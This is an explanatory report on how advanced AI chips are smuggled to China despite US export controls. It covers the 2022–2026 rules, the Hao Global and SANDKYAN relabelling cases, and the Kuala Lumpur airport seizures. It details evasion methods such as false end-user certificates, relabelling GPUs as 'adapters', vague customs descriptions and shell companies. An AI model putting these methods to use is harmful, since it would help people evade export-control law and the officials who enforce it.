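# Smuggling AI Chips by False Label and False Declaration through Southeast Asia

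## What is controlled, and how does a shipment prove what it is?

AI chip smuggling means sending advanced processors to buyers that a government bars from receiving them without its permission. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs do most of the world's AI computation. In October 2022 the United States began to require an export licence for shipments of the most advanced GPUs to China. An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular country or buyer. Smugglers have since sent chips through Southeast Asia to get around this rule. Prosecutors describe a pattern in which a company in the region orders the hardware as though for its own use, and someone then changes the boxes, labels or customs papers and sends the goods on.

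The method works because customs officers who handle AI hardware usually see only the cartons and a declaration that the shipper or the shipper's agent filled in, not the chips themselves.

### From chip to pallet

Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs in two forms. One is a card that slides into a standard server slot and can be shipped alone in a small box. The other is a bare module that works only on a baseboard, a large circuit board that usually carries eight GPUs and the switch chips that connect them.

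*NVIDIA DGX versus NVIDIA HGX What is the Difference*, from the server hardware review site ServeTheHome, explains how the baseboard came to be sold as an assembled unit. Server makers once designed their own boards, bought loose GPU modules and fitted them by hand. The work required exact torque, and one large manufacturer allegedly cracked many trays of GPUs by using too much thermal paste. Nvidia then standardised the board and began to deliver it with the GPUs and coolers already installed. With the H100 generation, builders can no longer buy loose modules and fit them themselves.

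Server makers buy the finished board and add ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and a metal case to make an AI server. Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, lists eight H200 GPUs and the links between them under a single catalogue code, so customers order them as one item.

Nvidia lists its own complete H100 server at 356 mm high, almost 90 cm deep and up to 130 kg, and Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* list one of its eight-GPU models at about 90 kg. Each server normally ships in its own large carton on a pallet. The same eight GPUs can also cross a border on a bare baseboard, without the case, power supplies or other parts that make a server look like a computer.

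### Marks and papers

Each level of this nesting has its own identification, and the deepest is the most reliable. Every Nvidia GPU has a serial number on a sticker, beside a bar code, and the same number is stored in the chip's electronics. According to Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding serial numbers, a technician can read it with a one-line software command once the machine is running with Nvidia's driver. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the main one and can often list the GPUs' serial numbers. The chip also holds a unique identifier that appears on no physical label. In the manual for its software tool, Nvidia recommends using this identifier rather than the board serial number to tell GPUs apart, because several GPUs on one board may share a serial number.

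A serial number identifies a single item, while a part number identifies its type, which determines whether a licence is necessary. Nvidia's *Export Regulations*, a searchable web page, matches part numbers to tariff codes and export control classification numbers. Tariff codes are the international numbers that customs authorities use to classify goods. Export control classification numbers come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia provides both codes "as is" and leaves the user responsible for getting them right.

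In the US classification, number 3A090 covers advanced chips, 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and a set of paragraphs ending in ".z" covers other products that contain them. A server maker therefore cannot remove a GPU from export controls by building it into something else.

The last document, the end-user statement, names the party that will run the hardware, and that party may not be the one paying for it.

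| Level | What identifies the goods | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Serial number and unique identifier in the electronics; serial number on a sticker | The operator's technicians; the maker, when a unit comes back for repair; an auditor who switches the machine on |
| Baseboard | Part number and serial number, on the board and in software | The server maker, at assembly |
| Server | Maker's model and serial number on the case | The maker; an auditor walking through a data centre or warehouse |
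| Carton | Brand, model and serial-number labels | Warehouse staff; the freight forwarder, who arranges transport and paperwork; a customs officer who inspects the goods |
| Pallet | Shipping marks, number of cartons, weight | The forwarder and the carrier |
| Commercial papers | Invoice, with seller, buyer, description and value | The forwarder and customs |
| Customs declaration | Tariff code | Customs |
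| Export papers | US export control classification | The exporter, the forwarder and US officials |
| Sale file | End-user statement | The seller's compliance staff; BIS, if it reviews the sale |

Hardly anyone in the right-hand column reads more than two or three of these identifiers. The maker can tie a serial number to a product and a customer but is not at the border. Customs officers rely on the shipper's words and codes, and those outside the United States have little routine reason to ask for an American control number. In ordinary trade, nobody checks the chip's own number against the invoice.

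Even a physical inspection may check only a server's label. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announces a New York indictment, reports an allegation that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers (non-working replicas) before a Commerce Department inspection. If so, they were counting on the inspectors to read the labels without turning on the machines.

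### The American rules since 2022

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They created new classifications for advanced chips and for computers containing them, and restricted supercomputers and equipment for making semiconductors (BIS, 2023). BIS said it was concerned that China would use AI models trained on these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

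A year later, BIS tightened the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It redrew the performance thresholds and added the ".z" paragraphs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary, describes two more changes. Exporters now had to notify the government before selling certain chips just under the threshold. They also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company took delivery.

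The 2023 rules extended licensing to more than 40 other countries, partly out of concern about smuggling. Malaysia and Thailand were not among them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to cover Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, a Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post.

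Policy towards China then loosened for one class of chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and in mid-January BIS turned the announcement into a rule. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now decide applications for these chips case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Lenovo's guide lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes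 a second. The H200 and the older H100 meet both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 and B300, from its Blackwell generation, do not.

The exporter must also certify a list of conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
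- The Chinese recipient screens its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment, on American soil, and confirms that the chips are what the application describes.

The laboratory test is unusual in this field because it checks the chips themselves rather than their labels. It also requires the chips to pass through the United States, where those entering for this purpose face a 25% tariff, according to Reuters reporting in the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

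Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports from licensing data that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 272,000 older-generation processors for four Chinese companies, 150,000 of them for the internet company Tencent. Nvidia took $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

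As of early December 2026, the main models (H100, H200, B200 and B300) all still need a licence for export to China. If the exporter meets the conditions, BIS reviews applications to ship an H100 or H200 directly from the United States case by case. It still presumes denial for the B200 and B300, and the Trump administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips in China. Since 19 November, BIS has also required licences for exports to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Nearly all the documented smuggling cases date from before that change.

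### How a lawful export becomes contraband

Until 19 November 2026, a server maker could send H100 servers to a Malaysian or Thai company without a licence, provided the company was not Chinese-owned and the servers were not for a Chinese customer. The servers were in the country legally, and the buyer could run them there for years.

US export controls still applied after delivery. They cover re-export, which is sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and even some transfers within a single country. If the Thai company sold its servers to a buyer in Shenzhen, that shipment needed its own licence, which it would almost certainly not have got. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's note on the January rule, says that the softer treatment of the H200 applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports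 of the same chip to China, for example from Malaysia, remain under the presumption of denial.

Stopping in another country on the way does not remove the need for a licence either. BIS's *News and Updates* reports a February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment. The company had shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and from there to a Chinese customer on a US restricted list. It agreed to pay about $252 million, which is twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows.

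BIS holds that hardware meant for a Chinese customer from the start already needed a licence to be shipped to Southeast Asia. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the agency's view that the control covers a sale "on behalf of" a Chinese company, for example one in which that company was the indirect purchaser. BIS maintains that the rule always meant this, while the firm allows that some exporters may have read it more narrowly. A criminal case therefore depends largely on who knew the real destination, and when. Whether an officer in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur may seize the goods depends on Thai or Malaysian law.

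### The usual sequence

The cases differ in detail, but most run through five steps.

1. A company in a country with easier access to the chips buys servers or GPUs from the maker or a distributor. It is often a pass-through company, one that buys as if for itself and sends the goods on.
2. The buyer names itself, or another acceptable firm, as the end user. The seller's compliance staff approve the order on the strength of that statement.
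3. Someone changes what the shipment appears to be. This may mean new cartons, another brand's label, a vague description on the invoice or a different tariff code.
4. The goods travel through one or more further places, where they change carrier or paperwork. This is transshipment, which is lawful in itself and common in the electronics trade.
5. The hardware arrives in China, where the real customer installs it.

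The New York indictment follows this order closely. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 and supplied false records showing itself as the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for the journey to China, though other smugglers have used false labels. The order can vary, since goods may pass through a free zone, where they can wait without formally entering the country, before anyone repacks them. A network may also tell only one lie. A server with its true label on the carton and a false end user in the sale records is as unlawful on arrival in China as one disguised as something else.

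### Allegation, plea and judgment

Much of the public detail about these methods comes from prosecutors, and not all of it has been proven. An indictment or charge sheet contains what the prosecution says it can prove. The Justice Department ends its New York announcement by noting that the charges are "merely accusations", and adds in a footnote that readers should treat every fact in the announcement as an allegation. The dummy servers and the $2.5 billion are therefore allegations.

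A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits to a court the facts behind a particular charge, usually in a signed agreement. But the admission binds only the person who makes it, and other people named in the same papers are still presumed innocent. Companies sometimes admit facts without a criminal trial. In a July 2025 settlement with BIS, for example, the software company Cadence Design Systems admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred controlled technology.

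A judgment records only what a court has decided about the offence, after a trial or on a plea. In Singapore's best-known case, prosecutors have charged three people with deceiving the server maker Dell about who would be the end user of its machines, as The Standard reported. A conviction would establish that they lied to Dell, but would not by itself establish where the servers went.

Press reports based on unnamed officials or traders rank below all of these. Some have been early and correct, but nobody has to defend them under oath.

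## How did Nvidia GPUs become "SANDKYAN" computer parts?

On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that led to what they call the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Court papers from the investigation also describe workers in New Jersey covering Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The conviction and the relabelling involve different defendants, though press reports often treat them as one case.

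Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global have admitted smuggling GPUs. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of hiring the workers who changed the labels, and Benlin Yuan, who runs an IT company in Virginia, of helping a Chinese customer try to recover GPUs that federal agents had taken. The same Hong Kong logistics company appears as a customer in all three accounts. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

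### Hao Global's orders

Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014 and left it idle for ten years. Covering Katy News reported that the company began buying GPUs in October 2024, operating from a vacant office suite in Sugar Land, a suburb of Houston. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). He said Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million in wire transfers that led back to China.

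The company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, about $22,900 per GPU, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Most headlines use this agreed price, rounded to "$160 million", but prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of the hardware reached China. Hao Global paid its supplier only $53 million, according to the court documents that Covering Katy News cites.

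The Wire China used Hsu's plea agreement to identify the supplier as Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In the first order, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per GPU. Hsu told Lenovo's American compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods, then sent shipping papers that listed them as "Computer Servers". The false end user and vague description were enough to get the shipment through. A logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore on 25 November, then on to Hong Kong.

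The second order was five times as large. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo exactly the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The full price was $55.6 million, or about $23,000 per GPU, so the deposit covered less than 3% of it. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The US did not then require a licence to export these chips to Thailand, so a Thai customer gave the seller little more reason for concern than an American one.

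Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three parts, the first of them 32 baseboards for collection in February. BIS agents stopped that part in Atlanta on 24 February, before it left the country. Covering Katy News reports a shipment of 32 chips, while The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would carry 256 GPUs worth about $5.9 million. The Wire China's figure is more likely, because Hsu had ordered by the board and CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which also draws on court documents, describes a shipment of GPU baseboards with "incorrect and misclassified shipping information".

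Most of the $50 million worth of hardware that reached China must have travelled in other shipments, since the November 2024 boards cost only $10.8 million. Investigators say shipping records show Hao Global's GPUs passing through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the plea agreement, two Chinese companies funded the purchases through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Hsu thus routed both money and cargo through Southeast Asia, and used a false end user in Thailand.

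Fortune Global has one owner on paper, but The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen logistics firm called Shengda controls it. Someone used a Shengda email address to register Fortune Global's website, and one of its suppliers described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not answer the publication's questions, and after it received them, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English website went offline.

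### What the sellers could have known

The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". The description of a domestic sale fits the October order better than the January one, for which Hsu had named a Thai end user.

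A sale between two companies in the United States needs no export licence, so the seller relies on the buyer to say where the goods will go next. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a licence, and he supplied false end-user certificates.

Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done more to check its customer. *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a note on the case from the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for a certificate. Hsu's orders show the limits of a certificate, which depends on the honesty of the person who signs it. Visiting the vacant office, or asking how a company with almost no assets would pay $55.6 million, would have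 tested him better.

The network had sources besides Lenovo. On 13 May 2025 agents searched a New Jersey warehouse where workers were relabelling GPUs. They found two bills of lading (the receipts that carriers issue for cargo) in the discarded packaging, both naming a GPU retailer in Southborough, Massachusetts, as the seller. An invoice on one pallet listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s from an American supplier, and Australia as the destination. The warehouse therefore probably held goods from several purchasers.

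The complaints against Gong and Yuan do not name the Massachusetts retailer or charge it with anything, and they do not attribute the New Jersey goods to Hsu. They link his purchases to the relabelling through a warehouse firm that received a Hao Global shipment in New York on 15 March 2025 and later leased the New Jersey warehouse. The $160 million is Hsu's figure, while the complaints connect about $31 million of goods to Gong and Yuan.

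### "Stick labels in warehouses"

The Wire China reports that Hsu changed methods because the Atlanta seizure drove him to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York. The dates are consistent with this explanation. On 12 March, sixteen days after the seizure, a New York shipping company began filing export declarations for "adapters" that agents later connected to the scheme.

Most public information about the relabelling comes from O'Neill (2025), *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement on which a magistrate judge found probable cause against Gong. A logistics company in China sent the warehouse firm instructions that gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents. Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese company arranged for "engineers" to "test and inspect" it. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired these engineers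 and that their real job was to hide Nvidia's name.

One of the workers told agents that he had done this four or five times. On 2 April 2025 Gong added him to a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, and he drove to the jobs in Gong's vehicle. The labels were always at the warehouse when he arrived. Gong never told him what they were for, but he had seen Chinese videos about the export ban and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

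The messages suggest careful preparation. On 29 April one member asked for measurements so that the new labels would cover both Nvidia's trademark and the bar code. That evening another reported that the group had finished 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. On 7 May someone posted a photograph of a baseboard with eight SANDKYAN labels. The wording of the labels was less consistent. A message of 8 May described new labels reading "adapter module" and "made in China", but on 13 May agents found cartons marked "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan".

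### The visit of 12 May and the seizure

On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse. The original source of the tip is not public, though Grunewald said the person reported it "out of the goodness of their heart", without a reward. The same day agents interviewed a representative of the warehouse firm, who had once watched the engineers work and photographed opened boxes of Nvidia products. The representative said 14 pallets were in the warehouse, 26 more were on the way, and two engineers would come on 12 May.

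An undercover agent spent about an hour there that day. He saw two men opening boxes of baseboards, removing Nvidia labels and sticking preprinted SANDKYAN labels over the product codes. When he spoke to one of them in Mandarin, the man said they had to cover all the original labels for "export purposes". The agent asked about the export problems, and the man replied they should not discuss them.

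The next day the undercover agent came back with a colleague. Every pallet from the day before now carried SANDKYAN labels. Someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. The agents removed all the GPUs and other controlled equipment, which they valued at more than $30 million.

They then checked the export paperwork. US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more. Between 12 March and 13 May the New York shipping company had filed declarations for "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board", which matched the false labels. In each one, the company gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination, claimed that the goods needed no licence, and left the export control classification blank.

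The exporter on these filings was a company with a Colorado address, but agents who went there found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. The contact person worked for a Shenzhen technology company that prosecutors link to the Hong Kong logistics company. A bill of lading from mid-March listed three pallets of "adapter groups" going straight to Hong Kong, and the invoice called them 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Agents believe that these were Nvidia GPUs, though nobody has reported opening those boxes.

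### The million-dollar inspection

The people waiting for the New Jersey goods did not know the government had seized them. They thought the undercover agent was a thief. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS statement supporting the case against Yuan, describes how investigators used this mistake.

A Mandarin speaker whom Fox connects with the Chinese companies contacted the agent on 20 May and offered $1 million for the goods. He asked the agent to make up an invoice so an American company could justify the payment. He also wanted his own people to check the hardware first.

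Yuan's company is the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing firm that provides IT services for data centres. The Wire China names the two as Asiacom Americas and Beijing Asiacom. Yuan's alleged involvement began on 21 May, when a senior employee in Beijing added him to a group chat about getting the goods back. He supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. On 23 May another member told him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or where the merchandise was going, and he replied, "Alright."

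On 27 May, while undercover agents watched, the inspectors opened every box and counted the contents against a list. Their instructions showed photographs of Nvidia labels beside boards with SANDKYAN labels, so they could recognise the relabelled goods. Someone then wired $1 million to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks arrived the next morning, BIS agents openly detained the cargo. A member of the group chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

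Fox's inventory includes 91 baseboards with eight H200s each, 20 baseboards with older A100 GPUs, 31 servers from the American maker Supermicro, and 14 boxes of loose H200s. He values the lot at about $30.3 million. The inventory also includes 23 Nvidia baseboards whose part number and model BIS listed as unknown "due to label modifications".

### A story for BIS

On 3 June BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer who had been outside the warehouse and said he represented the owner, a second Colorado company. Yuan and two senior employees of the Beijing parent then discussed how to answer. Fox quotes their documents, which describe several weak points. The Colorado company was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". If the group named a certain Singapore company as the supplier, BIS might look into its bank records. There were no contracts, orders or invoices linking the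 supposed buyers, so someone would have to write them. Someone also suggested building the shell company a simple website.

A member of another chat explained that the end-user forms should list the modules and cards as maintenance stock for domestic American use, and the servers as equipment for renting out computing power.

In a voice message on 7 June about presenting his own company as the customer, Yuan said that the dates on the papers would be wrong and asked, "wouldn't it be quite obvious?" Prosecutors cite such exchanges as evidence that he helped to shape a false story, but his words could also support a defence that he was warning his colleagues against it. When BIS detained the goods in May, he had also asked what the Hong Kong company's relationship to them was and said that the reply should be "based on the facts".

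The evidence about a separate batch of 85 A100s is similarly mixed. These GPUs went into storage at Yuan's office in Sterling, Virginia, in late May, and an employee who was cooperating with investigators told them. A contact linked to the Shenzhen company asked the employee to cut off the Nvidia labels and attach new ones. According to the employee, Yuan did not want false labels on the GPUs because he thought they would look suspicious. The employee removed the original labels, gave them to the investigators and attached no new ones. He then received a parcel from Hong Kong with hundreds of preprinted labels, including SANDKYAN ones.

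Agents followed the GPUs to a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports, where they found the pallet already covered in labels reading "Contactor controllers". The packing slip named a German company as the recipient. An employee of the Shenzhen technology company had registered the German company at a German consulate in China, using his own passport. After the agents' visit, the papers changed to describe the same 85 GPUs as "PCIE Modules" bound for Taiwan, with end-user certificates signed by the Singapore company. BIS detained the GPUs on 6 June. Four days later, agents opened all 26 boxes and found A100s worth about $663,000.

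### What the false brand changed

The descriptions varied from shipment to shipment:

| Date | Goods | Description | Stated end user or destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 60 H100 baseboards | "Computer Servers" | End user in the United States | Reached Hong Kong through Singapore |
| February 2025 | 32 baseboards, or 32 chips | Misclassified | AI company in Thailand | Stopped in Atlanta |
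| March 2025 | 23 pieces that agents believe were GPUs | "Sandkyan Adapter Group" | Logistics company in Hong Kong | Agents believe it reached Hong Kong |
| March to May 2025 | Shipments that agents link to the same network | "Adapter group", "adapter module", "adapter board" | Freight facility near Toronto airport | Went on to Hong Kong, according to Fox |
| June 2025 | 85 A100 GPUs | "Contactor controllers", then "PCIE Modules" | Germany, then Taiwan | Detained before the flight |

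If smugglers falsify only the declaration, an officer who opens a shipment of "adapters" will find cartons marked Nvidia. The SANDKYAN labels made the carton and the part inside match the export filing. O'Neill calls this a common tactic for avoiding inspection. It works on handlers who check only labels and papers.

The 23 baseboards that BIS listed without a part number or model suggest that the labels could also hinder a trained investigator.

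The labels changed neither the hardware nor the serial numbers stored in the GPUs' electronics. An eight-GPU baseboard looks the same under any brand, and the undercover agent recognised the boards while the workers were still covering them up. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so the new name did not help a Chinese owner get a broken board repaired by Nvidia.

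The false labels did not change the records that others held. Lenovo had records of what it sold to Hao Global and when, banks had records of the transfers from Hong Kong and Southeast Asia, and carriers had records of the pickups and flights. The relabelling also created evidence, including a chat with 20 to 30 members, a worker who talked to agents, and a parcel of labels addressed to an office where one employee was already cooperating. Agents searched for SANDKYAN and found no sign that the company existed, so the name made it easy to link each document it appeared on to the same scheme.

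### Where the cases stand

On 10 October 2025, Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and has agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence. According to his plea agreement, Hsu, a naturalised American, could also lose his citizenship and be deported. Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 and let him remain on bond until then. The Wire China's article of 1 March mentions his plea but no sentence.

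Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. Yuan faces up to 20 years for conspiring to violate export control law, and Gong up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle goods. Their trial was due to begin in Houston on 15 June 2026.

By then the government's policy had become an issue in the case. President Trump's announcement on H200 sales to China came hours after prosecutors made the charges public. Lawyers for one of the men argued that more information about the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over unpublished White House material on the policy, as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported. He had indicated that refusal would justify dismissing the case. The department replied that the communications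 were privileged.

On the substance, prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence to send these chips to China in 2025, whatever the president announced afterwards. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that they call a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify to this. The timing favours the prosecution, since Trump's announcement came about six months after BIS had detained the goods. The announcement also concerned licensed sales to approved customers, which the complaints do not describe, and did not cover the A100s in the seized shipments.

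Hoyt reversed himself late on 15 June. In an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their duty to disclose evidence even without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). That removed the immediate threat of dismissal but did not decide whether either man had broken the law. As of mid-June, the trial had no new date.

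## Why were servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport?

Smugglers shipped the AI servers seized in two cases at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026 under the vague description "computer components", probably to avoid a permit requirement. Since July 2025, anyone who moves high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia has needed a permit, while ordinary computer parts usually need none. Malaysian customs officials said the smugglers wanted to avoid detection. They did not mention false brand labels, whereas the workers in New Jersey had changed the labels on goods to match false export filings.

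### Two seizures, four months apart

On 5 June, airport customs enforcement officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the airport's free zone, Malay Mail reported. The servers had arrived by air, declared as "computer components". Customs announced the seizure three weeks later and valued the servers at RM52.92 million (almost US$13 million), including duties and taxes.

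Zulkifli Muhammad, then the airport's customs director, said the servers came from one Asian country and were bound for another. The papers listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions, according to his account in The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). CNA reported that he would not name either country or say where the chips were made. Officers had detained one person by then, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil*. They had also summoned the Malaysian freight forwarder to help with the investigation. That does not make the company a suspect, since forwarders usually fill in the papers with information from the sender.

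On 15 October customs officers found 30 more servers in the same free zone. Aspalila Ag Tuah, by then the airport's customs director, valued them at RM49.5 million, about $12 million. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, a Reuters story, gives the false description as "electronic components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), based on an Associated Press story, gives it as "electric components". The difference probably arose in translation. These servers were also travelling between two unnamed Asian countries without a permit, and customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

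Aspalila suspected that one syndicate was behind both shipments and linked it to at least five cases involving chips worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures total RM102.4 million, so the other cases were small unless the true total was far above RM100 million. She gave no details of those cases.

Neither director named the chip model, the seller or the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* calls China the most likely destination, which is a fair guess given the demand there for smuggled GPUs. The Malaysian permit rule covers only chips of American origin, so officials presumably believe these are American. The public evidence consists mainly of what two officials told reporters. It is much thinner than in the Houston case, where sworn statements list GPU models and trace the companies involved.

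Officials announced no charges with either seizure, and no arrests had been reported over the October shipment by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*. In mid-November the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported into Malaysia had been re-exported, and whether those shipments were legal, but it announced no findings, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

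### A computer, a part or a chip

Nearly all trading countries take the first six digits of their tariff codes from an international list, the Harmonized System, and add further digits of their own. The list has separate entries for computers, computer parts and chips.

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | A complete server, with or without GPUs |
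| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Video cards, in the Malaysian tariff |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | An Nvidia GPU board or an unfinished server, in American rulings |
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that are processors or controllers | A loose GPU chip, before anyone mounts it on a board |

In *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection put a Dell server that can hold up to six GPUs under tariff code 8471.50. The agency agreed to the same code for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a full cabinet of AI hardware with 72 GPUs. An ordinary server that stores a company's email falls under that code too. So even from a correct tariff code, Malaysian customs could not have known that the servers contained AI chips.

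The tariff code for computer parts covers more than loose components. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of incomplete automatic data processing machines* (2019) classed "barebones" servers as parts, including a version that already had its case, motherboard, power supply and cables. A pallet of large metal boxes that look like servers can therefore be truthfully declared as computer parts.

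GPU boards can also be classified as computer parts, although the US government has argued otherwise. A cryptocurrency company imported Nvidia mining boards in 2021, each with a GPU, memory and an aluminium case, and later tried to recover the tariffs it had paid on them. Customs had accepted the code for computer parts, but government lawyers argued in court that the boards belonged under a code for parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Judge Wang (2026) chose the code for computer parts. The boards work only when connected to a computer that has its own central processor.

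"Computer components" would have been a vague but defensible name for baseboards or loose GPU cards. But customs says it found server units, and a complete server is a computer. Officials have quoted only the description on the papers, so it is unclear whether the sender also used the wrong tariff code. A wrong code alone could be an honest mistake. The officials' case depends on the claim that the sender chose the description to hide AI chips, which they have not yet had to prove.

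### No duty to evade

Avoiding tax hardly explains this declaration, though smugglers often misdescribe goods for that reason. Malaysia belongs to the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement of 1996, whose members agreed to abolish customs duties on computers, computer parts and integrated circuits. Treayo, an unofficial tariff look-up site, lists a Malaysian import duty of 0% and a sales tax of 5% for the code that covers complete servers. It lists the same rates for video cards, so declaring a server as a video card would save an importer no tax.

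The 5% sales tax also helps explain the odd figure of RM52.92 million for the June seizure. If customs valued each of the 72 servers at RM700,000, they would come to RM50.4 million, and a 5% tax would bring the total to exactly RM52.92 million. Officials have not confirmed this calculation. If it is right, the "duties and taxes" in their figure were only the sales tax an importer would have owed on the servers.

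Goods in transit normally owe no import taxes because nobody is importing them. The carrier DHL tells customers that businesses in Malaysia's free commercial zones may qualify for exemptions from import duty and sales tax. The Malaysian treasury therefore stood to collect little or nothing from the servers, however they were declared.

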